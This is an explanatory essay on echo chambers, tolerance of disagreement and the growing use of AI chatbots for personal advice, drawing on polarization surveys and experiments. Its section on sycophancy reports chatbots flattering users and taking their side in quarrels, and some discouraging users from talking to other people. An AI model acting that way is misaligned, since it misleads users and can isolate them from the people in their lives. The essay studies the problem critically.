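# Echo chambers, tolerance of disagreement and advice from AI

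## Echo chambers, tolerance of disagreement and advice from AI

After a quarrel with a friend, most people want to know whether they were in the wrong. In the past, they usually asked someone who knew both people, such as a sister or another friend, who might well say they owed an apology. Now they can describe the quarrel to a chatbot such as ChatGPT before speaking to anyone. The chatbot has only their account, and its reply will often favor them. They may decide who was to blame before they tell another person about the quarrel, if they ever do.

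Some people already do something close to this. One American respondent to the survey behind Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) described arguing with a boyfriend about how often to be intimate. The respondent never discusses this with friends and writes to ChatGPT about it instead, saying that the AI "validates my feelings with reasoning."

Researchers have long asked whether people who hear mostly agreement become less willing to listen to those who disagree, and the evidence on like-minded groups is mixed. Conversational AI raises the question again, now about private life as well as politics. People use both "echo chamber" and "tolerance" to mean several different things, so the terms need clarifying first.

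### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). An epistemic bubble is a social setting that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. For example, people choose their Facebook friends because they like them, then rely on the same friends for news. Nguyen imagines someone whose network is made up entirely of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. They would keep that person well informed about opera and ballet, but might never mention that the country was sliding into fascism. Each professor is a good source, but together they cover too little.

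A bubble can also inflate confidence. Suppose someone thinks the Paleo diet is best and chooses trusted advisers because they agree. Their agreement was certain before any of them spoke, so it should count for very little. But the person can easily forget this and take the agreement as confirmation.

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust one another much more than they trust outsiders. Members come to see outsiders as dishonest, malicious or unreliable, and they give one another extra trust. To belong, they must accept the beliefs that justify this difference. They may still hear outside voices every day. Nguyen builds on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella on the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose steady attacks on the "mainstream media" gave listeners a reason to discount contrary reports before hearing them.

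Exposure to outsiders therefore affects people in bubbles and echo chambers differently. Someone in a bubble who meets the other side has no prior reason to dismiss it, so the missing facts or arguments can change their mind. People in an echo chamber have already learned to discount the same facts, and hearing them can even strengthen the original belief. Nguyen's toy example is a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that these people will deny the ghosts exist and call the group a cult. When the followers hear exactly that from outsiders, they dismiss it because they expected it, and they trust the leader more for having predicted it. The same pattern appeared among believers in the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, who held that a pizza restaurant hid a child-trafficking ring. When one of them entered it with a rifle, found no captive children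 and surrendered, others on his forum decided that he was a paid actor.

Nguyen's argument is conceptual, and its main empirical support is Jamieson and Cappella's work on talk radio, which was a decade old when he wrote. Even so, it changes how one should read other research. A study showing that most people see news from both sides is evidence against widespread bubbles, but it doesn't show whether people trust what they see. Many researchers use "echo chamber" for either a lack of exposure or a lack of trust, so the term doesn't reliably show which one a study measured.

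A chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel with a friend creates something like a bubble. The user doesn't hear the friend's version, which could still change their mind. But if the chatbot also describes the friend as manipulative and any apology as a tactic, the user learns to discount the friend's later explanations too. This is how an echo chamber works, on a very small scale. Few users report anything so extreme. In the Elon University survey, 6% of those who use AI for social or personal purposes said their chatbot at times discourages them from talking with other people.

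### Three meanings of tolerance

Tolerance of disagreement here means being willing to hear out someone who disagrees, take them seriously and deal fairly with them. This is the kind of tolerance most at stake in the dispute. Researchers can measure it by letting people choose which side's arguments to read, or by asking them after a personal conflict whether they would hear the other person out or try to make up.

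Much of the political research measures warmth instead. Respondents rate their own party and the opposing one on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and political scientists use the gap between the two ratings as a measure of affective polarization. Someone who gives 80 to their own side and 25 to the other has a gap of 55. The gap can widen because people have cooled toward opponents, but also because they have grown fonder of their own side.

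Political tolerance is narrower still, meaning the willingness to grant rights to groups one dislikes. In one standard method, respondents name the group they like least, then say whether its members should be free to give a public speech, hold a rally or teach in a school. A person who would rate the group at zero on the feeling thermometer but still defend its right to march counts as highly tolerant.

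People often dislike their political opponents without refusing to hear their arguments or wanting to deny them a platform, and the reverse also happens. A man may love his brother-in-law but leave the room whenever he starts on immigration, while a good debater may listen closely to people she can't stand. So if an experiment finds that an hour of discussion with like-minded people makes participants feel colder toward the other party, it hasn't yet shown that they would refuse to hear that party's arguments. It is even weaker evidence that they would deny its supporters a platform.

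### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not this is warranted. The simplest cases are factual, such as when a chatbot gives way to a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Researchers use the term social sycophancy when the AI endorses the user's actions, perspective or self-image, for instance by telling someone they were right to walk out of a friend's birthday dinner. Social sycophancy is harder to detect because there is no established correct answer to check the AI's response against.

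Much of the tendency comes from how developers train these systems. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but does not make it helpful in conversation. Developers then ask people which of two replies to the same message they prefer. They use these choices to build a second model, called a reward model, that predicts how much people will like a reply, and they adjust the chatbot until its replies score highly.

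People like agreement. Suppose raters choosing between two equally good replies pick the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. The reward model will then score agreement slightly higher, and further training will push the chatbot to agree wherever that raises its score, even if nobody intends this. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update within days because it made the chatbot too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed.

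Some AI products are more deliberately agreeable. AI companions are chatbots that serve as friends or characters to talk to. Robb, a researcher at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Education Week (2025) that they lack the friction of real relationships because their makers develop them to "be agreeable and validating." Developers have since worked to reduce sycophancy in general-purpose chatbots, with uneven results. In the Elon survey, 35% of those who use AI for social or personal purposes said it sometimes agrees with them too much.

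### How many people ask AI for personal advice

The share of people who say they get personal advice from AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 25% of American adults said in April 2026 that they had used AI to get advice on a personal matter, 19% had not but would consider it, and 50% ruled it out. Pew Research Center had asked in February about "emotional support or advice", which probably makes people think of more serious matters. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% of adults, or 20% of chatbot users, use chatbots for this. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share of all adults under 30 at about twice the 10% for adults overall.

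The Elon survey found a larger share, 27% of American adults online, using AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, but these included amusing oneself, which was by far the most common. Only 38% of these users, or about 10% of adults online, had asked for advice on personal matters in the previous six months. The tables that Rainie and Husser (2026) published with *The Rise of AI Companions* also show that younger users were more likely to have asked for such advice, with 43% of those aged 18 to 44 having done so, against 30% of those 45 and over.

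A tenth to a quarter of American adults is therefore a fair summary. Teenagers and students probably ask more. In a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice, though not necessarily about personal matters (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

Fewer pollsters have asked whether people turn to AI instead of a person. In a June 2026 YouGov poll, 13% of Americans, and 23% of those under 30, said they had confided in a chatbot about a problem or secret they had told no one else. In a 2025 survey, about one in three American teenagers who use AI companions had discussed something important or serious with the AI instead of a real person, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. Only 4% of these users had done so frequently, while 12% had done so occasionally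 and 17% once or twice, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *31% of teens find AI chats "as satisfying or more satisfying"*.

Two weaker surveys come closer to the opening case. *One in six Brits have chosen an AI chatbot over a friend* (Ingham, 2026) describes a commercial survey for the company thortful, in which one in six British adults had chosen a chatbot's advice over a friend's. The Korean-language article *I Like You Better Than People* (Kim, 2026) reports that a South Korean recruitment service asked 1,110 young job seekers whom they go to first with a worry. Friends came first with 31%, followed by AI with 26% and family with 18%. Job seekers who answer a recruitment service's survey may not resemble young Koreans in general, but the question is a good one that few others have asked.

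None of these numbers shows displacement, meaning that consulting AI causes people to consult other people less. Someone who tells a chatbot a secret might otherwise have told a friend, but might also have told nobody, in which case the chatbot displaced no one. Both kinds of user exist. *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (AFP, 2025) reports a YouGov poll which found that about 40% of young people in England turn to AI for advice, support or company. Nearly 20% of that group do so because it is easier than talking to a person, and one in ten because they have no one else to talk to.

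Users' stated preferences are mildly reassuring. In the Elon survey, 59% of users would rather have a conversation with friends or family, 11% would rather have one with AI, and 27% value both about equally. But Rainie and Husser found that 23% of the least sociable users prefer AI, against 4% of the most sociable. Among Pew's chatbot users, 72% say chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships, and the rest are split almost evenly between "help" and "hurt". However, it is hard to notice a conversation that never took place, and Gallup's researchers, whom Gault quotes, concede that they cannot tell from their data whether AI companionship "supplements or substitutes for human relationships."

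### From surveys to experiments

An experiment can get around this problem. Researchers assign people at random to, say, an agreeable chatbot or a neutral one, and compare the two groups afterward. Because studies use different scales, they often convert the difference into a common unit, the effect size d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. For example, warmth toward the opposing party on the 0-to-100 thermometer might have a standard deviation of 25 points. If people who used the agreeable chatbot average 35 and the others average 40, the difference is 5 points and d is 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, following the psychologist Jacob Cohen. At 0.2, the two groups overlap almost entirely. If one person were picked at random from each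 group, the one who used the agreeable chatbot would be cooler toward the opposing party about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.5, the figure is about 64%.

A small effect can still be important. A shift of 0.2 after one short conversation might fade by the next morning or build up over a year of daily use, and a single-session experiment cannot show which. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on d is roughly ±0.28, so a result of 0.2 is compatible with no effect. The margin shrinks to about ±0.09 with 1,000 people in each group.

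Experiments of this kind can test two claims that people often confuse. The first is that an agreeable AI makes people less willing to listen to those who disagree with them, because it has told them they are right. This could happen even if they still talk to friends as much as ever. The second is that consulting an AI first replaces the reasoning people would otherwise do with friends, colleagues and opponents, which could happen even if the AI's advice were balanced and frank. The two claims call for different remedies, and these may conflict, since a chatbot that flatters less and advises better gives its users less reason to consult a friend.

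## The case that like-minded company makes people less tolerant

People worried about the effects of agreement long before chatbots existed, and most of the evidence comes from studies of people discussing politics with one another. The argument assumes only that people who already agree spend a good deal of time together and that nobody present objects, even if none of them is foolish or malicious.

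### From agreement to dislike

Suppose six parents all mildly favor closing the street outside their children's school to cars, and each knows two arguments for the closure that the others haven't heard. After an evening of talking, each parent has heard ten new reasons to close the street and hardly any to keep it open. Nobody lied or left anything out on purpose, but the arguments were one-sided because all the parents already favored the closure.

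Approval then makes them more certain. *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, 2023) reviews earlier research on how groups reward members for voicing the majority's view, and how people become less ambivalent about an opinion when they keep hearing it from others who share it. One of the parents may have worried about deliveries to the shops on the street. People frown when she mentions this and nod when she praises the plan, so she soon stops bringing it up.

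After a few months the parents know a dozen reasons to close the street and perhaps one to keep it open. When a shopkeeper speaks against the plan, they can't think of a decent reason for his view, so they blame his character and decide he must care more about his takings than about children. They now dislike him and see little point in hearing him out.

The philosopher Robert Talisse thinks like-minded company can make people less tolerant even when they act in good faith. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's summary of his argument, talking with people who share our beliefs makes us more extreme and less open to other views, until we demonize those who disagree. On this account, political allies damage democratic habits more than opponents do.

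The early steps have direct experimental support. After a discussion, members of a like-minded group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they started with. This is called group polarization, and it concerns opinions, whereas affective polarization concerns feelings about the other side. The legal scholar Sunstein (2000) described group polarization as a statistical regularity that others had largely neglected. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in Colorado in which 63 citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

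Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, found that even people's anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after discussion, so the shift probably wasn't just a show of loyalty in front of neighbors. Politics probably makes the shift larger. In *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, Sunstein explains that groups move further when their members are conscious of a shared identity, as Republicans or Democrats are and jurors usually aren't.

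The shift is not automatic, however. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a study of structured deliberation, found no routine or strong polarization and, if anything, slight moderation. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* describes a long weekend in which more than 500 American voters discussed five national issues and moved closer together in their policy views. These events differed from the Colorado groups in several ways. The voters at the long weekend sat in groups that mixed the parties, and Sunstein attributes the lack of polarization at similar events to the organizers' briefing materials, which present competing claims on each issue. Hobolt and colleagues also cite studies in which like-minded groups moderated their views when the organizers encouraged respect and openness. The argument is therefore about unguided talk, which is what most political talk is.

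Isolation could make the effect last. Sunstein (2009) argues that once a group separates itself, its members can discredit information from outsiders, and then nothing stops their views from growing more extreme as they keep talking. In Nguyen's terms, the bubble has become an echo chamber. But more extreme opinions are not the same as intolerance, since a person can become quite certain that the street should close and still listen politely to the shopkeeper.

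### Discussion partners in 1996 and 2020

The political scientist Diana Mutz did the best-known work on tolerance itself. In *Cross-Cutting Social Networks* (2002), she used a national survey in which Americans described the people they talked politics with. People whose discussion partners mostly agreed with them could name fewer legitimate reasons for the other side's positions, relative to their own, than people with more cross-cutting discussion, meaning conversation with those who hold opposing views. They were also less willing to uphold the civil liberties of groups they disliked.

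A survey can't show whether varied company makes people tolerant or tolerant people choose varied company. Mutz therefore added a laboratory experiment in which she varied whether participants encountered political views that matched or clashed with their own. She concluded that exposure to clashing views helps cause tolerance. This is valuable support, but encountering an opposing view in a laboratory is much more limited than arguing with a colleague every week, and the experiment can't show how much years of such company would do.

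If like-minded company lowers tolerance, tolerance should fall in a country where such company grows. Mutz (2025) tested this in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* by repeating, in 2020, the survey she had run before the 1996 presidential election. She used the same questions in the same order, the same number of weeks before the vote. Interviewers asked each person to name up to three people they discussed politics with, and the 2020 version made clear that these could be people they knew online.

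Americans were talking about politics more in 2020 than in 1996. The average number of discussion partners rose from 1.66 to 2.01, and the share of people who could name nobody fell from 24% to 13%. The switch to online questionnaires doesn't explain the rise. The 1996 survey used only the telephone, and when Mutz randomly assigned some of the 2020 respondents to telephone interviews, their average was even higher, at 2.20.

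Nearly all of the growth was in like-minded partners. Politically neutral partners became less common, perhaps because people now read politics into more of what their acquaintances do. The number of opposing partners barely changed, although many observers had expected Americans to be cutting off people on the other side. Mutz suspects that people never chose most of their conversations with opponents, such as those with a disagreeing uncle or coworker.

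Political tolerance fell by about 9% of its 1996 level, a fairly small but statistically clear decline. The gap between the number of reasons people could give for their own positions and for opposing ones more than doubled, mostly because they gave many more reasons for their own. On policy issues, they named about as many opposing reasons as before, or slightly more. They named fewer only when Mutz asked for reasons to support the presidential candidate they opposed.

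The results also led Mutz to revise her theory that opposing discussion partners make people tolerant. When she counted like-minded and opposing partners separately, the number of like-minded partners predicted lower tolerance, while the number of opposing partners mattered much less. She writes that her earlier emphasis on opposing discussion "appears to have been misplaced." So someone could keep every friend who disagrees with them and still become less tolerant by gaining more friends who agree.

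The comparison gives some support to the causal theory, which would be in doubt if like-minded talk had spread while tolerance rose. It also rules out one popular explanation, that Americans became less tolerant because they stopped meeting people who disagree with them. The link between like-minded networks and lower tolerance was about equally strong in both years, so it was not peculiar to 1996.

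Mutz's comparison can't show that like-minded talk caused the fall in tolerance. Mutz surveyed different people in the two years, so nobody knows whether those whose circles became more uniform are the ones who became less tolerant. With only two points in time, anything else that changed in American politics over those 24 years could be the cause. The fall could also reflect how tolerance is measured, which is by asking people about groups they dislike. Americans now most often name right-leaning groups as the most threatening, and people may find some groups harder to tolerate than others whatever company they keep. Mutz also acknowledges that intolerance could be the cause, because intolerant people may prefer to surround themselves with those who agree with them.

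She ran no new experiment to settle this. She blames political leaders more than conversation, arguing that the public follows when leaders stop defending democratic norms. In an interview for the Annenberg School for Communication's *How Has Talking About Politics Changed in the Last Quarter-Century?*, she made a stronger claim, that the abundance of like-minded talk means "we're even more sure of our own views and intolerant of others' views." Her data are consistent with that claim but do not establish it.

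Like-minded company also has a benefit. In both years, people with more like-minded partners were more likely to say they would vote, and in 2020 they were more active in politics in other ways. Friends who agree make it easier to act because nobody raises doubts or takes offense. If the case is right, like-minded company makes people both more politically active and less tolerant.

### An experiment with British voters

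Hobolt and colleagues ran an experiment to test cause and effect. In late 2021 they recruited 724 supporters of Britain's two main parties, Labour and the Conservatives, through Facebook advertisements. Most of them joined one of 86 Zoom discussion groups of six to eight people. The researchers randomly assigned them to either a group made up entirely of their own party's supporters or one split evenly between the parties. They didn't tell participants how the groups were composed, but most people in the like-minded groups worked it out.

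Participants watched a five-minute video about the Conservative government's plan to tighten the asylum rules, then discussed it for half an hour. Facilitators asked each person for an opinion but otherwise mostly did not intervene. This makes the experiment a better guide to everyday argument than a briefed and moderated event, though participants were still strangers on a video call and were paid £20. They were also more educated than the general population and two to three times as likely to discuss politics regularly with friends.

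Before the discussions, Conservatives on average rated their support for the plan at 7.8 out of 10 and Labour supporters at 2.2, which left little room for either side to go further. Even so, like-minded discussion widened the gap between the parties by well over a point compared with mixed discussion.

Affective polarization was also about 5 points higher after like-minded discussion than after mixed discussion. The difference is a little less than a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual convention but notable for a half-hour discussion with strangers.

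Meeting opponents may itself warm people toward them, so a mixed group is not a neutral baseline. Affective polarization rose by 1.97 points in the like-minded groups and fell by 3.2 in the mixed groups, so the improvement in mixed company accounts for about three-fifths of the difference. The 1.97-point rise is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, and because it is a before-and-after change, the video may have contributed to it. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that people miss a benefit when they don't talk to opponents than to the claim that agreement itself makes people hostile.

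The effect on feelings was also uneven. Labour and Conservative supporters both shifted their opinions of the asylum plan, but like-minded company consistently increased hostility across the different measures only among Labour supporters. Hobolt and colleagues speculate that supporters of a party in opposition feel a stronger need to defend their side. The experiment can't test this because only one party was in opposition at the time.

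In a separate survey by the same researchers, Conservatives who thought almost all their friends voted Conservative scored over 20 points higher on affective polarization than those whose friends were evenly split, and the pattern was similar for Labour supporters. The effect in the experiment was about a quarter of that size. Perhaps years of friendship have a much larger effect than one conversation. Or perhaps much of the survey gap exists because people choose friends who share their hostility, in which case it greatly overstates the effect of like-minded company.

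Nobody knows whether the experimental effect would last, because the researchers measured feelings straight after the discussions. Attempts to make feelings warmer suggest that it might fade quickly. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combines the results of 77 treatments meant to reduce Americans' hostility toward the other party. They improved feelings by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, about the same as the size of the British effect. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three-quarters of the improvement had disappeared after a week. If colder feelings fade as fast as warmer ones, one evening of like-minded talk does no lasting harm. But people usually see their like-minded friends regularly, so the case depends most on whether repetition builds the effect up. A much larger field experiment on Facebook, which is part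 of the opposing case, reduced like-minded content for months and found no change in polarization.

### Acquaintances across party lines

Most people spend their lives in less uniform groups than the British ones. In *Partisanship Meets Social Networks*, Baldassarri and de Jong (2025) asked Americans around the 2022 congressional elections about the few people with whom they had discussed important personal matters in the last month, and about everyone they knew by name and would stop to chat with in the street.

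Forty-one percent of respondents had at least one person from the opposing party in their close circle. Acquaintances were more mixed, with about a third belonging to the opposing party on average. Even respondents with no one from the opposing party in their close circle said that about a quarter of their acquaintances belonged to it. Only 5% said all their acquaintances were on their own side.

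People with more mixed circles felt less hostile toward the other party, and the association was slightly stronger for acquaintances than for close ties. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents with many acquaintances from the other party felt 0.08 points warmer toward its supporters, and those with a supporter of that party in their close circle felt 0.06 points warmer. Among people in like-minded circles, those who discussed politics more with close ties on their own side were more hostile toward the other party, as expected if like-minded company makes people less tolerant.

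People can express dislike in a survey without giving anything up, so Baldassarri and de Jong also tested whether they would risk missing out on money to avoid a partner from the other party. They offered respondents extra money if both they and a partner solved a logic puzzle, and let them choose a supermarket worker or an engineer as the partner. When both potential partners came from the respondent's own party, 78% picked the engineer. Fewer did when the engineer belonged to the other party, even though the engineer still seemed more likely to solve the puzzle. The drop was 37 percentage points among people with mostly like-minded acquaintances and 23 points among those with more mixed ones. The corresponding difference for close ties was small and could have been due to chance.

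Baldassarri and de Jong propose that simply seeing political opponents corrects stereotypes about them, even if they are only nodding acquaintances who never discuss politics. Americans misjudge who belongs to each party, such as how many Democrats are union members or how many Republicans earn over $250,000 a year. People with more mixed acquaintances held fewer of these misperceptions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) also stress what people expect of the other side, and see these expectations as part of the reason political conversations have inconsistent effects.

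To test the idea, Baldassarri and de Jong asked a random half of respondents in a second survey to consider how similar their Republican and Democratic acquaintances were, in things like income and love of country, before answering questions about hostility. This half reported slightly less hostility than the rest. But the effect was no larger for people with more acquaintances from the other party, although one might expect it to be if real acquaintances were the cause. A reminder that opponents are ordinary people may reduce hostility regardless of how many of them someone knows.

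As with Mutz's surveys, the causation could run the other way, and Baldassarri and de Jong say they can't rule this out. They think it unlikely to explain everything, because politics plays a limited role in how people form relationships, and hardly anyone picks their neighbors or coworkers by party. This argument is more persuasive for acquaintances than for friends. Cross-party friendships may also be harder to maintain. *Cross-party friendships are shockingly rare in the United States, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which such friendships were associated with warmer views of opponents but slightly lower friendship quality.

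### Does dislike make people intolerant?

The British experiment and the American surveys mostly measure how people feel about opponents, so the case also depends on dislike making people less tolerant. Researchers have tested this by reducing people's dislike and checking whether they become more tolerant.

American experiments weaken the case. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood ran five experiments with 12,341 people in total and shifted their feelings toward the other party by the equivalent of three decades of change. Attitudes to dealing with opponents in person improved, but the researchers found no evidence of an effect on many political outcomes, including support for democratic norms. A larger project, described by the University of Rochester, tested 25 short online exercises on 32,059 people. Most exercises reduced hostility toward the other party, but only about a quarter reduced support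 for undemocratic practices. If hostility were the main source of that support, exercises that reduced hostility should usually have reduced the support too.

But America may be unusual. Lars Erik Berntzen of the University of Bergen and colleagues in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands tried the same approach in nine democracies, with about 2,000 people in each. Respondents named the parties whose supporters they liked most and least. The researchers told a random third of them that, according to research, the two groups have a lot in common, and asked them to list at least three similarities. A control group received neither the message nor the task.

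The exercise made people warmer toward the group they liked least by about 10 points out of 100 in Britain, 7 in Poland, and 3 to 5 in Germany, Sweden and Italy. It had no noticeable effect on feelings in France, Spain and Brazil. Across all nine countries combined, people who had listed similarities were less inclined to avoid their opponents, for example as friends, and less approving of discrimination against them. They were also more supportive of the opposing party's right to stand in elections, which is close to political tolerance in the narrow sense. Support for aggression against opponents did not change.

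These effects varied a good deal by country. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, at least one measure of personal conduct and one of political attitudes improved, though not always the same ones. In Italy, several outcomes got worse even though feelings had warmed, and the researchers can only guess why. Thinking about similarities may also make people more willing to befriend opponents without first liking the group more. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that warmer feelings toward ordinary supporters explain part of the change, but they randomly assigned only the exercise, not the feelings.

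Another part of the experiment is more relevant to the case because it tried to increase dislike. The researchers asked a further third of respondents to list differences between the two groups, expecting them to become more hostile. They did not, and in several countries they warmed slightly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reducing dislike can reduce intolerance, but the case about like-minded company requires that increasing dislike increases intolerance. That may well be true too, but the experiment could not test it because listing differences did not increase dislike.

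In the United States, people who listed similarities became neither more willing to mix with opponents nor more supportive of their rights. But their feelings toward opponents had warmed by only about 3 points, which could have been chance, so the result can't show whether a larger drop in dislike would make people more tolerant. Berntzen told the University of Bergen that American hostility may have become too entrenched for a short exercise to shift, and that the result "does not mean that polarization in the U.S. is harmless."

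That explanation doesn't account for the result from Broockman and colleagues, who did shift Americans' feelings and still found no effect on many political outcomes. In the United States, then, dislike seems to affect how people treat one another more than what rights they would grant. Mutz's evidence is also American and mostly about rights, so the fall in political tolerance she recorded probably had other causes besides growing dislike. The link between dislike and personal conduct matters more to someone deciding whether to hear out a friend after a quarrel, and the evidence for it is somewhat better.

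## The case that echo chambers are rare or do little harm

The evidence so far comes mostly from people talking to one another. Public worry about echo chambers has focused more on social media, where software decides which posts people see. Researchers can change a person's feed far more easily than that person's friendships, and some of their findings suggest that echo chambers are less common or less harmful than people fear.

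### A third fewer like-minded posts

The skeptics' best evidence is an experiment run on Facebook around the 2020 American presidential election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how much like-minded material users already saw. Facebook's software scores each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the researchers scored each page or group by averaging the scores of its followers or members. They counted a friend, page or group as liberal at 0.4 or below and as conservative at 0.6 or above.

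The median user got about half of their posts from like-minded sources and 15% from the opposing side, with the rest from sources in between. Only one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from their own side. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so a typical like-minded post might be a photo of a new kitchen from a cousin who votes the same way.

From late September to late December, the researchers then moved like-minded posts further down the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers, chosen at random. Like-minded sources supplied 36% of what these people saw, or 92 posts on an average day, compared with 54%, or 143 posts, in the control group.

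After the election the researchers compared the two groups on eight measures they had chosen in advance, including affective polarization, how extreme people's opinions were, what they believed about election misconduct, and their respect for election norms. The groups did not measurably differ on any of them. The estimated difference was at most 0.03 standard deviations on seven of the measures, and the researchers could rule out differences of 0.12 or more on all eight. Even a difference of 0.12 is well below what is usually considered small. They also looked for effects among subgroups, such as people with strong opinions or very like-minded feeds, and found none.

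Meta, which owns Facebook, helped run the study but could not block its publication. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and none of the academics took money from Meta.

People who think echo chambers do harm reply that three months is short compared with the years many participants had already spent on the site, and that someone who has learned to distrust the other party won't stop just because their feed contains fewer reminders to do so. Nyhan and colleagues accept that they could not test effects that build up over years, though they found no difference between newer and longer-standing users. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded posts and never increased them, and increasing them might do more harm than reducing them does good.

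The change was also milder than it sounds. More than half of the like-minded posts removed were replaced by posts from sources with no clear leaning, while the share of posts from the opposing side rose only from 21% to 28%. Participants also became more likely to click or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw. None of the eight measures covered whether people would hear an opponent out.

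An experiment on scattered individuals can't show what would happen if a whole platform changed, either. In *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, Törnberg (2026) simulated users who had no preference for like-minded company and left a community only when almost everyone around them disagreed. Each departure made the community a little more uniform, which could push out the next person, and mixed communities could end up almost entirely on one side. Personalized feeds sometimes slowed this by keeping dissatisfied users from leaving.

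A simulation shows only that this could happen, but real users do block their opponents. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, researchers had automated accounts follow Twitter users at random, some sharing the user's politics and some opposing them. They concluded that people sort themselves partly by blocking the other side.

### Where researchers look for echo chambers

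Estimates of how common echo chambers are depend heavily on how researchers define them. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered 129 studies of social media published by the end of 2023. Of these, 76 supported the idea that people cluster in echo chambers, 27 had mixed results, and 26 found little or no support.

A study's method largely predicts whether it finds echo chambers. Most of the studies analyzed data from social media platforms. In a typical one, researchers collect posts on a divisive subject such as vaccines, link users who share one another's posts, and run a program that looks for clusters with many links inside them and few to the outside. If the people in a cluster hold similar views, the researchers call it an echo chamber. Studies like this usually find echo chambers, while surveys that ask about everything a person reads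 and watches, including newspapers and television, usually don't.

Both results can be true of the same person. A woman who shares only anti-vaccine posts on Twitter may also watch the evening news and have a sister who is a nurse. The network study would place her in an echo chamber, but the survey would not. Two maps of the same platform can also differ. One study in the review found separate camps among Catalan parliamentarians on Twitter when it mapped one set of ties, but not when it mapped their retweets.

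Skeptics can fairly conclude that the network studies overstate the problem. Researchers often pick topics that already divide people, and their data over-represent the most active and committed users. Fifty-four of the studies covered the United States, and American and British studies find echo chambers more often than German, French or Dutch ones. Hartmann and colleagues add that journals may be more likely to publish studies that find echo chambers than studies that don't.

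But the surveys probably exaggerate how varied people's reading is, because people forget what they have seen and like to think of themselves as open-minded. Varied reading is also evidence only against bubbles. Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber requires distrust of outsiders, and Hartmann and colleagues found hardly any study that measured it. Neither the surveys nor the network studies can therefore show whether echo chambers of this kind are rare or common.

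The review is even less conclusive about harm. Nearly a third of the studies link echo chambers to polarization, but most of them are correlational, so people who were already hostile may have gathered together. The Facebook experiment is one of the few studies that tested the effect directly.

### Opponents who meet to fight

Some skeptics think people on opposing sides meet often but on bad terms, rather than being isolated from each other. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) studied more than 400,000 Dutch tweets about Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete"), a helper in the Dutch Sinterklaas celebration whom white people traditionally play in blackface. Opponents consider the character racist, while supporters see it as a harmless tradition.

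They first mapped who retweeted whom. Only 3.5% of these ties crossed between supporters and opponents, which looks like two separate echo chambers. They then mapped who mentioned whom by username, and 64.5% of those ties crossed between the two sides, which looks like a lively debate. Earlier researchers had tended to use one map or the other and reached opposite conclusions about whether echo chambers exist.

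Neither map shows whether a mention is friendly. Dutch speakers therefore labeled about 6,000 mentions as positive, negative or neutral toward the person mentioned, and the researchers trained a program on these labels to classify the rest. The researchers counted every retweet as positive. On the combined map, 96.6% of the ties within a side were friendly, but 81.6% of the ties between the two sides were hostile, and the exchanges between them consisted largely of insults and attacks.

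These figures have several weaknesses. The people labeling the mentions often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The program also used each person's position on Zwarte Piet as an input, so it may have classified messages as hostile partly because they came from the other side. Retweets counted as friendly by rule, and people mostly retweet their own side, so the ties within each side were bound to look friendly. The general pattern is still believable, since other researchers who read such messages by hand have also found a good deal of hostility. But this was a single, unusually bitter debate, and a small group of very active supporters of Zwarte Piet sent much of the abuse.

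The media scholar Axel Bruns goes further in *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation* (2026). He argues that isolation would have to be nearly total to cut people off from reality as critics fear, and that almost nobody is that isolated. Most people care little about politics and make friends for other reasons, while committed partisans need to know what their opponents are saying in order to attack it. Bruns cites research from the early years of social media which found that visitors to the white supremacist site Stormfront were more likely than visitors to Yahoo! News to read the *New York Times*. More recently, the far-right site Breitbart has often linked to the *Times*, mainly so that its readers can be angry at the paper.

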